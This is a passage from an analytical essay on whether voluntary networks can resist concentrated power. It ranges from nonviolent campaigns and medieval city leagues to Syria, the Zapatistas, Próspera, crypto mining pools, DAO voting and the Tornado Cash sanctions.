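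The success rate has since fallen steeply. Chenoweth extended the data to 2019 and found that 65 per cent of nonviolent campaigns had succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent since 2010, compared with about 8 per cent of violent campaigns since 2010. In September 2022 *The New York Times* reported from the same research that about one in six mass protest movements had succeeded in the early 2020s. That figure covers a short period, and some campaigns had little time to succeed, but it continues the earlier decline.

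| Period | Nonviolent campaigns that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1900–2006 | 53 per cent |
| 1990s | 65 per cent |
| 2010–2019 | Fewer than 34 per cent |
| Early 2020s (preliminary) | About 17 per cent |

Part of the reason is that campaigns have become smaller. At its peak, the average nonviolent campaign involved about 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Chenoweth also thinks recent movements rely too much on street demonstrations, which social media makes easy to call, and too little on strikes and other forms of refusal that take months to organise.

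Governments have also learned to counter collective action. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (2026), by Egorov and Sonin, who helped devise the coalition model, reviews research on how dictators stay in power. Dictators appoint loyal people to jobs that need competent ones, and they restrict the media even though this makes their own officials less efficient. Both choices make more sense if rulers mainly fear that others will act together.

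The pattern of censorship found in China fits this explanation. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites and checked which ones the censors removed. In a 2013 paper they reported that censors were no more likely to remove posts criticising the government than other posts, but removed large numbers of posts about events that might bring crowds together, even when the posts supported the government. Such censorship let citizens complain but made it hard for them to find out who else was ready to act.

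The campaign data include only movements that grew large enough to notice, so they miss those that a government stopped at the start. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the original dataset left out some campaigns and that many of those it counted as nonviolent involved riots. These criticisms matter more for the comparison between peaceful and violent methods than for the decline, which appears in both.

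Success in this data also means something narrower than preventing the concentration of power. In October 2025, young protesters in Madagascar demanded that President Andry Rajoelina resign. An elite army unit joined them, Rajoelina fled the country, and within days a colonel from that unit became president. The soldiers' refusal to protect the government was decisive, but the protesters had no way to ensure that the soldiers would hand over power. Such refusals would also become a weaker check if machines could do the work of soldiers and officials.

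### What successful resistance has had in common

In the successful cases, the victims could generally see the abuse, they soon learned that others had seen it too, and the strong party was not yet stronger than all of them combined. Two events in Germany allow a fairly close comparison. In March 1920, rebel troops marched into Berlin and installed a right-wing official, Wolfgang Kapp, as chancellor. The elected government fled, and it was clear to everyone what had happened. Trade unions and ministers called a general strike, and about twelve million workers joined. Many civil servants refused to take orders from Kapp, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days.

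Papen's removal of the Prussian government in July 1932 looked more lawful, because President Hindenburg had signed the decree under the constitution's emergency powers. The dismissed ministers went to court, which in October ruled partly for each side. The constitution should have made clear whether the removal was legal, but its emergency powers left this in doubt. Union leaders decided against a strike, partly because more than five million people were unemployed and some might have taken the strikers' jobs. This complicates the comparison, since the workers were weaker in 1932 as well as less certain about the law.

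A coalition's strength is the combined strength of the members who actually take part. Suppose each of the forty towns is 95 per cent likely to join a boycott, and each decides independently. The boycott has only about a 13 per cent chance of success if it needs every town, but a chance above 99 per cent if any thirty-four are enough. A network with more strength than it needs can therefore succeed despite a few free riders and a few towns that take the company's bribe. This is why Bremen's refusal to join the Hansa's embargo did not save Norway from it.

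A coalition's spare strength doesn't last if the strong party keeps growing, and that growth may break no rule. The company could buy one warehouse a year, and the towns might see nothing worth a boycott until it tried to tax them. In the coalition model, three towns with powers of 3, 4 and 5 can expel a company with a power of 11 but not one with a power of 13. They would have to act while the company was still at 11, when it might not have done anything wrong.

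## Whether networks survive attack and pressure from outside

A town can join a boycott by keeping its ships in port. If the company responds with armed ships, the forty towns need a fleet, and somebody has to pay for it before the fighting starts. Each town is tempted to leave the cost to the others, which is why defence is a textbook example of free riding.

### Who pays for the fleet

Suppose forty coastal towns share a fleet, and every 10 coins a town gives to it save each of the forty towns 1 coin in losses to raiders. Together the towns get back 40 coins for every 10, but the town that gives the 10 gets back only 1. If all forty towns give 10 coins, each ends up 30 coins better off. If thirty-nine pay and one keeps its money, the free rider ends up 39 coins better off. A town gains 9 coins by keeping its money whatever the others do, so if each town considers only its own gain, none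 will pay for the fleet voluntarily.

One big town can change this. If it does 30 per cent of the coast's trade, and losses are proportional to trade, it saves 12 of every 40 coins and will pay 10 on its own. The economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser used this reasoning in 1966 to explain why the United States paid so much of NATO's cost. The small towns then get protection for nothing, but the fleet belongs to the big town, which can decide whose harbour to defend.

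A state avoids the problem by taxing everyone, and economists have usually concluded that only a state can provide enough defence.

### Defence as many separate goods

Coyne and Goodman (2020), in *Polycentric Defense*, object that this argument treats defence as a single good that a whole nation consumes together. In practice, people defend themselves against many different threats, most of which affect only some of them. A lock protects one house. A metal detector at a stadium protects only the people inside, so the owner can recover its cost through ticket sales. Even missile defence isn't fully shared across a nation, because one interceptor can't protect New York and Los Angeles at the same time, so each city could pay for its own.

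Coyne and Goodman also think that many defenders have advantages over one. On 11 September 2001, the passengers of Flight 93 stopped the hijackers from reaching their target while the federal government was still struggling to respond. During the American civil rights movement, Black activists who could not rely on the police organised their own armed guards. A system with many defenders has no single point of failure, and none of them has a monopoly of force that it could turn on the public. For defence on a national scale, they rely on Chenoweth and Stephan's study of nonviolent campaigns, but such campaigns have succeeded much less often since 2010.

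Coyne and Goodman accept that some threats could affect everyone in a country, but argue that most do not. As an example, they pointed out that when Russia annexed Crimea, it was not threatening to conquer the whole of Ukraine. Less than two years after their article appeared, Russian troops were advancing towards Kyiv and out of Crimea into southern Ukraine. A threat that begins locally can still concern everyone, because each place the attacker takes makes the next one easier to reach. Ukrainian volunteers did much of what Coyne and Goodman would predict, such as buying drones and vehicles for the troops. But the government also conscripted soldiers, barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving, and depended on weapons from other states.

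The example of the interceptor also counts against them, because the attacker chooses which city to strike. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War why this matters so much. When two forces with equally good weapons fire at each other from a distance, the larger one can concentrate its fire, so strength grows with the square of numbers. If a force of *a* ships destroys a force of *b* ships, the survivors number

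√(a² − b²)

Suppose the company has ten armed ships and each town has one. After fighting a single town, the company has √99, or about 9.95, ships left. But in a channel so narrow that only one ship on each side can fight at a time, the two sides lose ships one for one.

| Where and how the towns fight | Company's losses | Towns' losses |
|---|---|---|
| Open water, one town at a time | 2.3 of 10 ships | All 40 |
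| Open water, all together | All 10 | 1.3 of 40 |
| Narrow channel, one town at a time | All 10 | 10 of 40 |

The table simplifies real battles, but it gives a fair idea of where local defence works. Towns that guard mountain passes or narrow channels can each defend themselves, and an attacker will wear itself out. Towns on an open coast or a plain have to pool their ships, which again raises the question of who pays for them.

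### Why territorial states displaced city leagues

Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900, by the count of the American sociologist Charles Tilly. He summed up his explanation in 1975 by writing that "war made the state, and the state made war". Rulers needed money to win wars. To raise it, they had to count their subjects, assess their property and send out collectors, and then build courts and offices to manage the resistance. This administration outlasted each war and made the next one easier to pay for. Rulers who failed to build one lost their land to those who had.

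Rich cities could defend themselves for a long time without a large population to recruit from, because they could borrow money and hire soldiers. Their advantage faded as armies grew. By the 1690s Louis XIV had over 300,000 men under arms, more than any league of merchants could hire. Tilly thought the winners were states that had both many people to recruit and enough commerce to tax.

The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt thought war was only part of the answer. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), he compared France with the Hansa and the Italian city-states, all of which grew up as trade revived in the late Middle Ages. A king with final authority over a territory could reduce the number of local coinages, weights and courts that made trade expensive. He could also stop one town from leaving the costs to another. The Hansa had no such authority over its members, which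 kept their own coins and measures.

Spruyt also emphasised credible commitment, the ability to make promises that others have reason to believe. The merchant guild study dealt with whether merchants could trust a ruler, whereas Spruyt asked whether a foreign king could trust the merchants. A king could punish subjects who broke a treaty he had signed. The Hansa's assembly could also sign treaties, but each town's council decided whether to follow them.

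The English repeatedly asked for a list of the Hansa's members and were frustrated never to get one. After the Danes seized several English ships in 1468, the English government held the whole league responsible and arrested Hanseatic merchants in London. The Hansa replied that it was not a corporation and had no common seal or council that could make one town answer for another. This was a clever defence against a claim for damages, but it also gave others a good reason not to sign treaties with the Hansa.

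The last step in Spruyt's account is recognition. Rulers preferred to deal with others like themselves, who had clear borders and could answer for everyone inside them. As more of Europe came under such rulers, towns and lords had more reason to join a state or to copy one. Recognition has become more valuable since then. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that conquerors have hardly ever eliminated a recognised state since 1945, though they often did so before. An unrecognised network does not have that protection.

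The Dutch Republic is a problem for any simple version of this argument. It was a union of seven provinces whose delegates had to consult home before important votes, yet it won its independence from Spain and lasted until 1795, which shows that a league can defend itself without a king. It also fits the example of the fleet. Each province paid a fixed share of the war costs, and Holland, which was rich and had enough at stake to pay about 58 per cent, usually got its way.

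### Iceland, the Hansa and the Swiss

The table compares six networks, three medieval and three recent. It shows who attacked or put pressure on each network, what the network could mobilise, and who deserted it. None is a perfect example of a voluntary network, but each governed itself for some time without accepting full control by the state that claimed or wanted its territory.

| Network | Who attacked or pressed it | What it could mobilise | Who defected | Outcome |
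|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic commonwealth | Norwegian crown | Chieftains' followers, no common force | Leading chieftains | Submitted to Norway, 1262–64 |
| Hanseatic League | Denmark, England, Moscow, German princes | Embargoes, war tolls, hired ships | Cologne, and many inland towns | Won several wars, then faded; last assembly in 1669 |
| Swiss confederation | Habsburgs, Burgundy, France | Compulsory militias | Zürich in 1442, Vaud in 1798 | Survived five centuries, then became a federal state |
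| North-east Syria | Islamic State, Turkey, the Syrian government | About 100,000 fighters, oil, American support | Arab tribes in 2026 | Dissolved in August 2026 |
| Zapatista communities | Mexican army, paramilitaries, criminal groups | A few thousand lightly armed fighters, public sympathy | Families who accepted government aid | Survive in a looser form |
| Próspera | Honduran government and courts | Investors' money, a treaty claim | The Honduran state, its original sponsor | Still operating, with no valid basis in Honduran law |

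Icelanders governed themselves from about 930 without a king, an army or any officials to carry out court judgments. A farmer chose one of several dozen chieftains to represent him in court and in disputes, and could switch to another. In this respect the chieftains resembled Friedman's competing agencies. But a chieftaincy was also property that its owner could sell or leave to his heirs. By the early thirteenth century about half a dozen families held nearly all of them. The church tithe, which began in 1097, had helped some chieftains grow rich, because they owned churches and kept part of the tithe whether or not their followers were happy with them.

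These families then fought one another for about forty years. As the coalition model describes, none could safely trust an ally after a victory. King Hákon of Norway did not have to invade, because chieftains who wanted help against their rivals became his retainers. He made one of them, Gissur Þorvaldsson, his earl in Iceland in 1258. Between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders agreed to pay him tax, and in return he promised peace and regular shipping. Iceland had little timber to build its own ships, so shipping was a chokepoint that the Norwegians controlled. The commonwealth lost its independence mainly because power inside it had already become concentrated, so the king had only a few men to win over.

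The Hansa lasted longer and could fight when it had to. After King Valdemar of Denmark captured the trading town of Visby in 1361, the towns sent a fleet that lost badly, and Lübeck executed its commander. In 1367 a larger group of towns met at Cologne, agreed on a toll on shipping to pay for a new war, and threatened to stop trading with any town that stayed out. They won, and the peace of 1370 gave them four Danish fortresses for fifteen years, along with two-thirds of the revenue from the surrounding district. The toll and the threat served the same purpose as a state's taxes, but the towns agreed to them only for the length of the war.

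Defections became harder to prevent when the other side offered more. Cologne, which had refused Bruges in 1358, accepted special privileges from the English in 1468 and kept trading in London while the other Hansa merchants were in prison. The Hansa expelled Cologne, fought the English at sea, and recovered its privileges in 1474. The league could still beat a distracted kingdom, but it gave its members much less help on land. When the elector of Brandenburg broke Berlin's self-government in the 1440s, the other towns gave it no effective help, and Berlin eventually dropped out of the league. In 1494 the ruler of Moscow closed the Hansa's office in Novgorod, and in 1598 Elizabeth I closed the one in London. Only nine towns sent delegates to the last general assembly in 1669.

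The Swiss are the best historical case for a league without a central government. Their cantons beat Habsburg armies in 1315 and 1386. In 1476 they beat Charles the Bold of Burgundy, one of the richest rulers in Europe, twice in four months. For most of this time they had no common treasury or permanent common army. Each canton required its own men to serve, and the terrain often helped them, as at Morgarten in 1315, where they trapped the Habsburg army between a steep slope and a lake.

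The Swiss cantons also fought one another. Zürich allied with the Habsburgs in 1442 during a quarrel over land, and the other cantons fought it until it gave up the alliance in 1450. Foreign powers also had reasons to leave the confederation alone. French kings hired Swiss soldiers by the thousand from the sixteenth century and preferred a neutral neighbour in the Alps.

The cantons were not voluntary networks internally, however. Several of them ruled conquered districts whose people had no vote, and Bern had governed French-speaking Vaud in this way since 1536. In January 1798, with French troops on the border, Vaud rebelled. Bern fell in March, after most other cantons had sent little help, and France replaced the league with a centralised republic. The league survived its defeat because stronger states found it convenient. Napoleon restored the cantons in 1803, and the great powers recognised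 Switzerland's neutrality in 1815.

### North-east Syria

Abdullah Öcalan, the jailed founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), read Bookchin in prison and called his own version of Bookchin's ideas "democratic confederalism". When the Syrian government withdrew from Kurdish areas during the civil war, Öcalan's followers set up local communes and councils there. From 2015 their main defence was the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a Kurdish-led alliance with Arab and other members, which the United States armed to fight the jihadist group Islamic State. At its height the SDF held about a quarter of Syria, with major oil fields and border crossings, according to Arab News' *What did Syria’s Kurds gain as the SDF gives up autonomy?* (2026). It had around 100,000 fighters, according to The Insider's *Лидер сирийских курдов объявил о роспуске вооруженных формирований*.

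No other network in the table had a comparable force, yet this one collapsed in a few days. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government in Damascus wanted the north-east back, and talks on merging the two armies stalled. In January 2026 government troops attacked. Arab tribes that had fought beside the SDF for years changed sides, and within 48 hours the SDF had to leave the provinces of Raqqa and Deir ez-Zor, as Syria Direct's *‘They left overnight’* (2026) reports.

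The tribes objected to the conscription of Arab men by the SDF, and they believed the SDF spent the money from oil fields in Arab areas on Kurdish areas, according to Drop Site News' *Syrian Government Gains Ground in Northeast Syria After Arab Tribes Defect*. Like the people of Vaud, they lived under a self-governing system that they felt belonged to someone else. An administration that conscripts people does not meet the test for a voluntary arrangement, however its councils are organised.

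The SDF's other weakness was its dependence on one ally, the United States, which came to prefer the new government in Damascus. Relying on a single protector makes a network vulnerable because nobody inside it can replace that protector. *How pressure and months of stalling finally brought about the SDF's dissolution* (Oweis, 2026) cites sources who said that long American pressure had made it futile to carry on. On 25 August the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, announced that the force and the autonomous administration were dissolving, according to Xinhua's *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces dissolution* (2026).

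The Kurds' defeat was only partial. By October about 6,000 former fighters had joined four brigades of the Syrian army based in Kurdish areas, according to KurdPress' *Turkey calls for accelerating the process of integrating the Syrian Democratic Forces* (2026). Abdi became an adviser to the president. Damascus has agreed to three hours of Kurdish lessons a week in schools, though Kurdish parties want much more, and the governor of Hasakah province is the SDF's own nominee. The Kurds probably would not have won these terms without an army to give up, but the government now has the only army, so the terms depend on its goodwill.

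### The Zapatista communities

The Zapatistas of southern Mexico have lasted longer with far fewer weapons. On 1 January 1994 about 3,000 rebels, most of them Maya farmers, seized several towns in the state of Chiapas. The Mexican army drove them out within days. After large demonstrations in Mexico City, President Carlos Salinas called a ceasefire on 12 January. The army attacked again in February 1995, but the following month Congress passed a law that suspended the arrest warrants against the rebels while talks continued.

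The Zapatistas run their own schools, clinics and courts in scattered communities, with councils whose members rotate so that nobody holds office for long. They could not have won a war against the Mexican army, but they were protected because killing poor farmers in front of foreign journalists would have hurt the government politically, and because they held little that the government badly needed. Pressure continued by other means. In December 1997 paramilitaries in the village of Acteal killed 45 people, most of them women and children, from a pacifist group that sympathised with the rebels.

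Financial pressure has worked more slowly. The Zapatistas refuse government aid, so a family that wants it usually has to leave the movement. Since 2019 a federal programme has paid farmers a monthly wage to plant trees if they have 2.5 hectares of land available. This gave families in Chiapas a strong reason to seek their own land titles, and no official had to order anyone to leave the movement. The harbour company's private discounts would work the same way.

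In late 2023 the Zapatistas abolished their autonomous municipalities and regional councils and gave more authority to small local governments in each community. They said this was partly to prepare for violence from criminal groups fighting over routes to Guatemala. They were still hosting international gatherings in August 2025. Their survival is good evidence that a poor, lightly armed network can withstand a government's hostility for more than thirty years, but weaker evidence about what would happen if the state decided to retake their land regardless of the consequences.

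### Próspera, read in two ways

Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, has no army and has faced legal rather than military pressure. Honduras created the legal regime for such zones in 2013, and Próspera opened in 2020 with its own regulations, low taxes and private arbitration in place of the national courts. Its investors include Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen. Congress repealed the law in 2022 under President Xiomara Castro, and the Supreme Court ruled the zones unconstitutional in September 2024. The judges were unanimous on that point but voted eight to seven to void the zones from their creation, according to El Heraldo's *La PGR espera que Próspera busque conciliación con el Estado de Honduras*.

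Próspera's American parent company had already taken Honduras to the World Bank's arbitration centre, ICSID, and demanded about $10.7 billion, close to a third of the country's annual output. Much of the coverage still uses that figure, but El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto* (2026) reports that the company has since cut its claim to about $1.63 billion and that one arbitration specialist expects an award in 2028. The case continued after Honduras left ICSID in August 2024, and the country rejoined in August 2026 under a new conservative president, Nasry Asfura.

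Supporters see a voluntary community under attack by a state. Residents and firms chose to join under legal guarantees that Honduras had written, and the company says the regime was to last for fifty years. Roger Stone, a longtime ally of Donald Trump, takes this view in strong terms in *Próspera Under Attack*, published in his newsletter, Stone Cold Truth. He argues that the Supreme Court never ordered anyone to close businesses and that it wanted to protect people who had invested in good faith. He also reports that the local government in Roatán has listed 267 businesses in the zone as illegal.

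Events in September 2026 give this reading some support. Próspera swore in a "civil prosecutor" whose powers include the forced collection of taxes (Infobae, *Próspera ZEDE juramenta nuevo fiscal civil en medio de la disputa jurídica*, 2026). The state's lawyers then asked prosecutors to investigate him and the zone's technical secretary for treason and usurping public functions (El Heraldo, *PGR acusa a dos figuras de ZEDE Próspera*). A government can put pressure on a network without sending soldiers by threatening its officers with prison, just as it can put sanctions on software without seizing computers. A few days later Próspera proposed talks, and the state's chief lawyer said he was willing to listen.

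Critics see rich investors putting pressure on a poor state. Fernando García Rodríguez, who was Castro's commissioner against the zones, told the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria that Próspera was trying to become a state within a state. He recalled that when the Supreme Court rejected an earlier version of the scheme, Congress dismissed four of the judges who had voted against it. If the government removed judges who opposed the scheme before giving its guarantees, those guarantees are poor evidence that Hondurans consented. People in the neighbouring village of Crawfish Rock fear that the zone will expand and take their land. Another article in la diaria argues that investors who want to escape the state still depend on weak governments to cede territory and on a strong one to protect them.

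The arbitration supports that last point, because Próspera's strongest weapon is a treaty between states. Honduras argued that the company should have gone to Honduran courts first. Proceso Digital's *Honduras pierde primera batalla ante CIADI por demanda de Honduras Prospera Inc* reports that the tribunal rejected this because the Supreme Court had already upheld the repeal, which made such a case pointless. A community of ordinary people with no foreign company behind it could not have brought the arbitration. Nobody could sue the Hansa in this way or rely on its promises.

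Both readings contain much truth because they concern different people. Those who joined Próspera did so voluntarily, but the Hondurans who would pay the award and the villagers next door never had a choice. Próspera is also small. It advertises more than 500 companies and 1,700 residents, though according to la diaria's critical article, most of its firms exist only online and it has finished just one residential building. Its power to press Honduras comes almost entirely from money and treaty law, and either side may still lose.

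### The networks missing from the record

We cannot estimate a survival rate from six cases, and the historical record is not a fair sample. States keep tax rolls, treaties and court archives, which later states preserve, while many people who governed themselves left no such records. The political scientist James Scott argued in 2009 that hill peoples in mainland Southeast Asia had stayed out of reach of states for about two thousand years. They moved often, grew root crops that tax collectors could not easily find or seize, and in some cases may have given up writing on purpose. If he is right, some of the most successful networks are the hardest to count. Specialists dispute parts of his account, partly because the evidence is thin.

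Networks that failed quickly are also underrepresented in the historical record. A league of villages that lost its first war in a single summer would leave even less trace than the hill peoples did. Medieval Iceland and the Hansa are famous partly because Icelanders wrote sagas and Hanseatic merchants kept accounts. Networks that lasted long enough to produce writers are bound to look sturdier than average.

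Comparing networks only with the states that survived makes the networks look worse than they were. Most of the 500 political units in Tilly's count for 1500 had disappeared by 1900, and many of those were small principalities that disappeared despite having a prince, a court and taxes. Small size may have been a greater handicap than the lack of a ruler. The Hansa's general assemblies, which began in 1356, outlasted many kingdoms.

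Historians usually classify a league as a state once it has learned to tax its members and raise a common army, as they do with Switzerland and the United States. Those powers also give a league a better chance of surviving, so the successful leagues tend not to be counted as networks. Advocates of polycentric government can fairly claim some of these successes, but anarchists cannot, because the Swiss cantons compelled their men to fight, and the American states gave Congress the power to tax after their first, looser confederation had struggled to pay its soldiers.

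## Whether digital networks stay decentralised

Online networks leave far more complete records than medieval leagues did. A wiki stores every edit, and a public blockchain (a ledger shared by thousands of computers) stores every payment and vote, including those of projects that later failed. Researchers can measure who holds power in thousands of voluntary networks and how that changes from week to week. Conditions for voluntary order are also unusually good online, because few members face violence and most can leave without moving house. If power still concentrates in these networks, geography and armies can't be the whole explanation.

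### Open protocols and the services built on them

A protocol is a set of rules that lets computers run by different people work together. Nobody owns the email protocol, and anyone can set up a mail server without asking permission. Most people use a protocol only through a company's service, such as Gmail, so the protocol can stay open for decades while a few services take nearly all the users.

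Mark Nottingham argued in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023) that open standards may be necessary to prevent centralisation but are not sufficient. The document is RFC 9518 in the series that contains the internet's technical standards, though it gives his own view and not that of the body that sets them. He thinks the causes of centralisation are often economic, and that a standards body has little control over them.

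Power tends to concentrate online in three ways. Large operators have lower costs or steadier income, users settle on the most convenient provider, and some networks give richer members more votes.

Email shows how much convenience matters. Running a mail server used to be fairly simple, but anti-spam measures have made it a job for specialists, so most organisations pay a large provider to do it. Each provider also sets its own spam rules. If a provider with hundreds of millions of accounts rejects a small server's mail, the small server has little recourse, but the provider would hardly notice if the small server rejected its mail. Tools that keep out spammers can therefore also keep out small competitors, which is the problem Cowen saw in any network able to punish outlaws.

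XMPP, an open protocol for chat, had a different weakness. People on different services can talk to each other only if both operators allow it. Google's chat service allowed this from 2006, but Google dropped the feature in 2013 when it moved users to a new product. No rule obliged Google to stay connected. Nottingham thinks laws that require large services to connect with their rivals show more promise than standards alone, a view close to the polycentric position.

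### Mining pools and staking services

Bitcoin has no central bank. Computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle. About every ten minutes, the winner adds a block of payments to the ledger and collects a reward. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the total computing power. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the total would win about once in two years on average, and would have roughly a one in eight chance of winning nothing for four years. Miners therefore join pools, which share the rewards. A pool with 30 per cent of the power wins about 43 blocks a day and can pay its members steadily, so large pools attract more miners.

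In 2025 two Bitcoin mining pools, Foundry USA and AntPool, together found roughly half of all blocks. Anyone who controls more than half of the computing power can keep chosen payments out of the ledger and undo their own recent ones. But the pools mostly don't own the machines, and miners can switch pools in minutes. When a pool called GHash.io briefly passed half in June 2014, miners left, the pool promised to stay below 40 per cent, and its share never recovered. Miners can't switch as easily from Bitmain, the Chinese company that made about four-fifths of the machines in a Cambridge University survey published in 2025.

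In September 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with staking, in which owners of its currency, ether, lock some up as a deposit that they lose if they cheat. Their computers, called validators, take turns proposing blocks and vote on one another's blocks, with influence proportional to the deposit.

| Share of staked ether | What its holders could do together |
|---|---|
| More than a third | Stop the network from making blocks final, until penalties shrink their deposits |
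| More than half | Choose which blocks count, and so keep chosen payments out |
| More than two-thirds | Make final whatever valid blocks they like |

Running a validator on Ethereum requires a deposit of at least 32 ether, worth about $50,000 in early December 2026. People who have less money, or don't want to look after a computer day and night, hand their ether to a service. The largest, Lido, gives them a tradable token in return, which becomes more useful as more people hold it. In 2022, holders of the separate token that governs Lido voted overwhelmingly against limiting its growth, and in 2023 Lido had nearly a third of all staked ether. It has since lost share to competitors, and by late 2025 it had about a quarter. That share also overstates how concentrated control is, because dozens of separate companies run Lido's validators and people who deposit ether can now delay its decisions.

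These figures support the case for decentralisation more than a snapshot of market shares would. Both GHash.io and Lido lost market share without a regulator intervening. But a handful of operators could still reach a threshold if they colluded or if one government gave them all the same order.

### Michels's iron law and 683 wikis

Wikis don't sell votes, and a small one costs almost nothing to run, so they are useful for studying whether growth alone turns a voluntary group into an oligarchy. The sociologist Robert Michels thought it did. He studied European socialist parties and concluded in 1911 that even organisations devoted to democracy end up under a few leaders, because the organisation becomes too complex for ordinary members to run and the leaders acquire an interest in keeping their positions. He called this the iron law of oligarchy.

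Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), tested it on wikis hosted by Wikia, now Fandom. They began with all 76,473 wikis created there before April 2010, kept the 1 per cent with the most contributors, and removed those with corrupted data. That left 683 wikis, on subjects such as video games and television shows, each with a complete week-by-week history.

They looked first at administrators, who can delete pages and block users. A wiki can appoint as many as it likes, so a shortage of posts can't explain a closed elite. Yet larger wikis were less likely to appoint them. Other things being equal, the odds of adding an administrator in a given week were 19 per cent lower when the number of contributors was 2.7 times as large. By the same estimate, a wiki with ten times as many contributors would have odds about 38 per cent lower.

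Shaw and Hill also found that as wikis grew, administrators made more of the edits to policy pages and undid more of experienced contributors' changes. Both effects were statistically clear but very small, at fractions of an edit per week in a typical wiki. An undone edit may also reflect an ordinary disagreement about content. The study is therefore good evidence that early leaders tend to let few others join them, but weak evidence that they then abuse their power over other contributors.

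Konieczny's earlier *Governance, Organization, and Democracy on the Internet* (2009) was more optimistic. It followed the evolution of one important Wikipedia policy and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. Wikipedia is one unusually large and closely watched case, whereas Shaw and Hill's result is an average, and they noted that some of their wikis looked much more democratic than others. So the iron law seems to describe a strong tendency.

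### Votes that money can buy

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group whose members use tokens to vote on proposals, which software can carry out automatically. Many DAOs run financial services on Ethereum, such as lending or currency exchange. Most follow the rule of one token, one vote, so a member can buy influence openly, much as a shareholder can.

Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power in 39 of 48 active public DAOs with large treasuries. Low turnout makes the concentration worse. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) puts the usual turnout at about 5 per cent of the tokens in circulation, so someone with 2.6 per cent of the tokens can outvote all other voters combined. Balietti, Saggese and colleagues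 (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, report that voters who each cast more than 5 per cent of the votes on a proposal control 76.2 per cent of the voting power.

Some of this concentration comes from rules that were meant to protect the members. Where tokens give votes as soon as someone acquires them, an attacker can buy or borrow enough to pass a proposal, then sell or return them. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion for a few seconds, used it to win a vote in a project called Beanstalk, and transferred the project's reserves to themselves, keeping nearly $80 million. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs, ten of which relied on buying tokens on the open market.

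The usual remedy is to give votes only to people who lock up their tokens, so that an attacker would be stuck with a stake in the project they had just robbed. None of the DAOs in the sample that did this had suffered such an attack. But owners dislike locking up money for up to four years, so many hand their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them, keeps the votes and gives the owner a tradable claim to most of the profits. By September 2025 a single intermediary held 53 per cent of the votes in the DAO Curve, 57 per cent in Angle and 65 per cent in Balancer. The defence against hostile outsiders had put one insider in control. The league of towns would face the same conflict if it gave three rich members charge of its ships. Nottingham warned in *What Can Internet Standards Do About Centralization?* that centralisation "has a habit of popping up elsewhere" when designers remove it from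 one place.

Designers have also tried to limit the power of wealthy members by making votes grow more slowly than tokens. Under quadratic voting, votes equal the square root of the tokens spent. Someone with 10,000 tokens gets 100 votes and someone with 100 gets 10, so a hundredfold advantage in wealth becomes a tenfold advantage in votes. But the richer member can split the tokens evenly among 100 accounts and get 1,000 votes, or among 10,000 accounts and get 10,000, which is one vote per token again.

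To stop one person from using several accounts, someone has to check who owns each one. Only two of the 48 DAOs verified identities through a central party. In one of them, Goldfinch, members had registered just 0.43 per cent of the tokens to vote. To limit the power of wealth, a voluntary network with anonymous members must give up some anonymity or some decentralisation.

### Tornado Cash

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program on Ethereum that hides where money came from. This began the strongest test so far of whether software can resist a state. Users pay a fixed sum, such as 1 or 100 ether, into a shared pool and later withdraw it to a new account. A cryptographic proof shows that one of the deposits was theirs without revealing which. In 2020 the developers had given up their power to change the pools, so nobody could switch them off.

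The Treasury said Tornado Cash had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019, some of it for North Korean hackers. That figure was close to the total that had ever passed through it, of which the analysis firm Elliptic traced about $1.5 billion to crime. Some users had lawful reasons for privacy. Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, said he had used it to donate to Ukraine.

| Part of the service | Who controlled it | What happened |
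|---|---|---|
| Pools on Ethereum | Nobody | Kept working |
| Main website | The developers | Went offline |
| Source code | GitHub, owned by Microsoft | GitHub removed it, then restored it within weeks |
| Gateways between wallets and Ethereum | Mainly the companies Infura and Alchemy | Both blocked Tornado Cash |
| Dollar tokens in the listed accounts | Circle, which issues them | Circle froze about $75,000 |

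The sanctions then affected block production. Most validators get their blocks from specialists called builders, who arrange the payments for profit and send their offers through a go-between called a relay. This arrangement brings in more money, so nearly everyone adopted it. In late 2022 a single relay carried nearly 80 per cent of Ethereum's blocks, according to *SoK* (2022), a survey of the subject. The company that ran it, Flashbots, had chosen to follow the sanctions.

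*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that, at first, relays which promised to comply supplied more than 80 per cent of the blocks made this way, although all of them let some forbidden transactions through. The website MEV Watch put their share of all blocks at 79 per cent in November 2022. These figures measure the share of blocks from such relays, not the share of validators that had decided to censor transactions. Many validators probably just took the best offer.

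Sanctioned transactions still got through, because one willing block producer could include them. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if 79 per cent of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits about a minute on average and has a 90 per cent chance of getting in within two minutes. *Blockchain Censorship* (2023), by Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues, found that the delay grew by 85 per cent on average. To block a transaction permanently, the censors would also have had to reject other people's blocks, which takes more than half of the staked ether, and they never tried. Validators also moved to relays without filters, and by February 2023 the share of blocks complying with sanctions had fallen below half.

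The pools survived another attack in May 2023, when someone tricked the DAO that governed other parts of Tornado Cash into approving a proposal with hidden code, and gained enough votes to control the DAO. The attacker couldn't touch the deposits, for the same reason that the Treasury couldn't.

In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the pools. The Treasury could block the property of foreigners, but the court held that a program nobody can control is not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025, and a judge in Texas declared them unlawful the following month.

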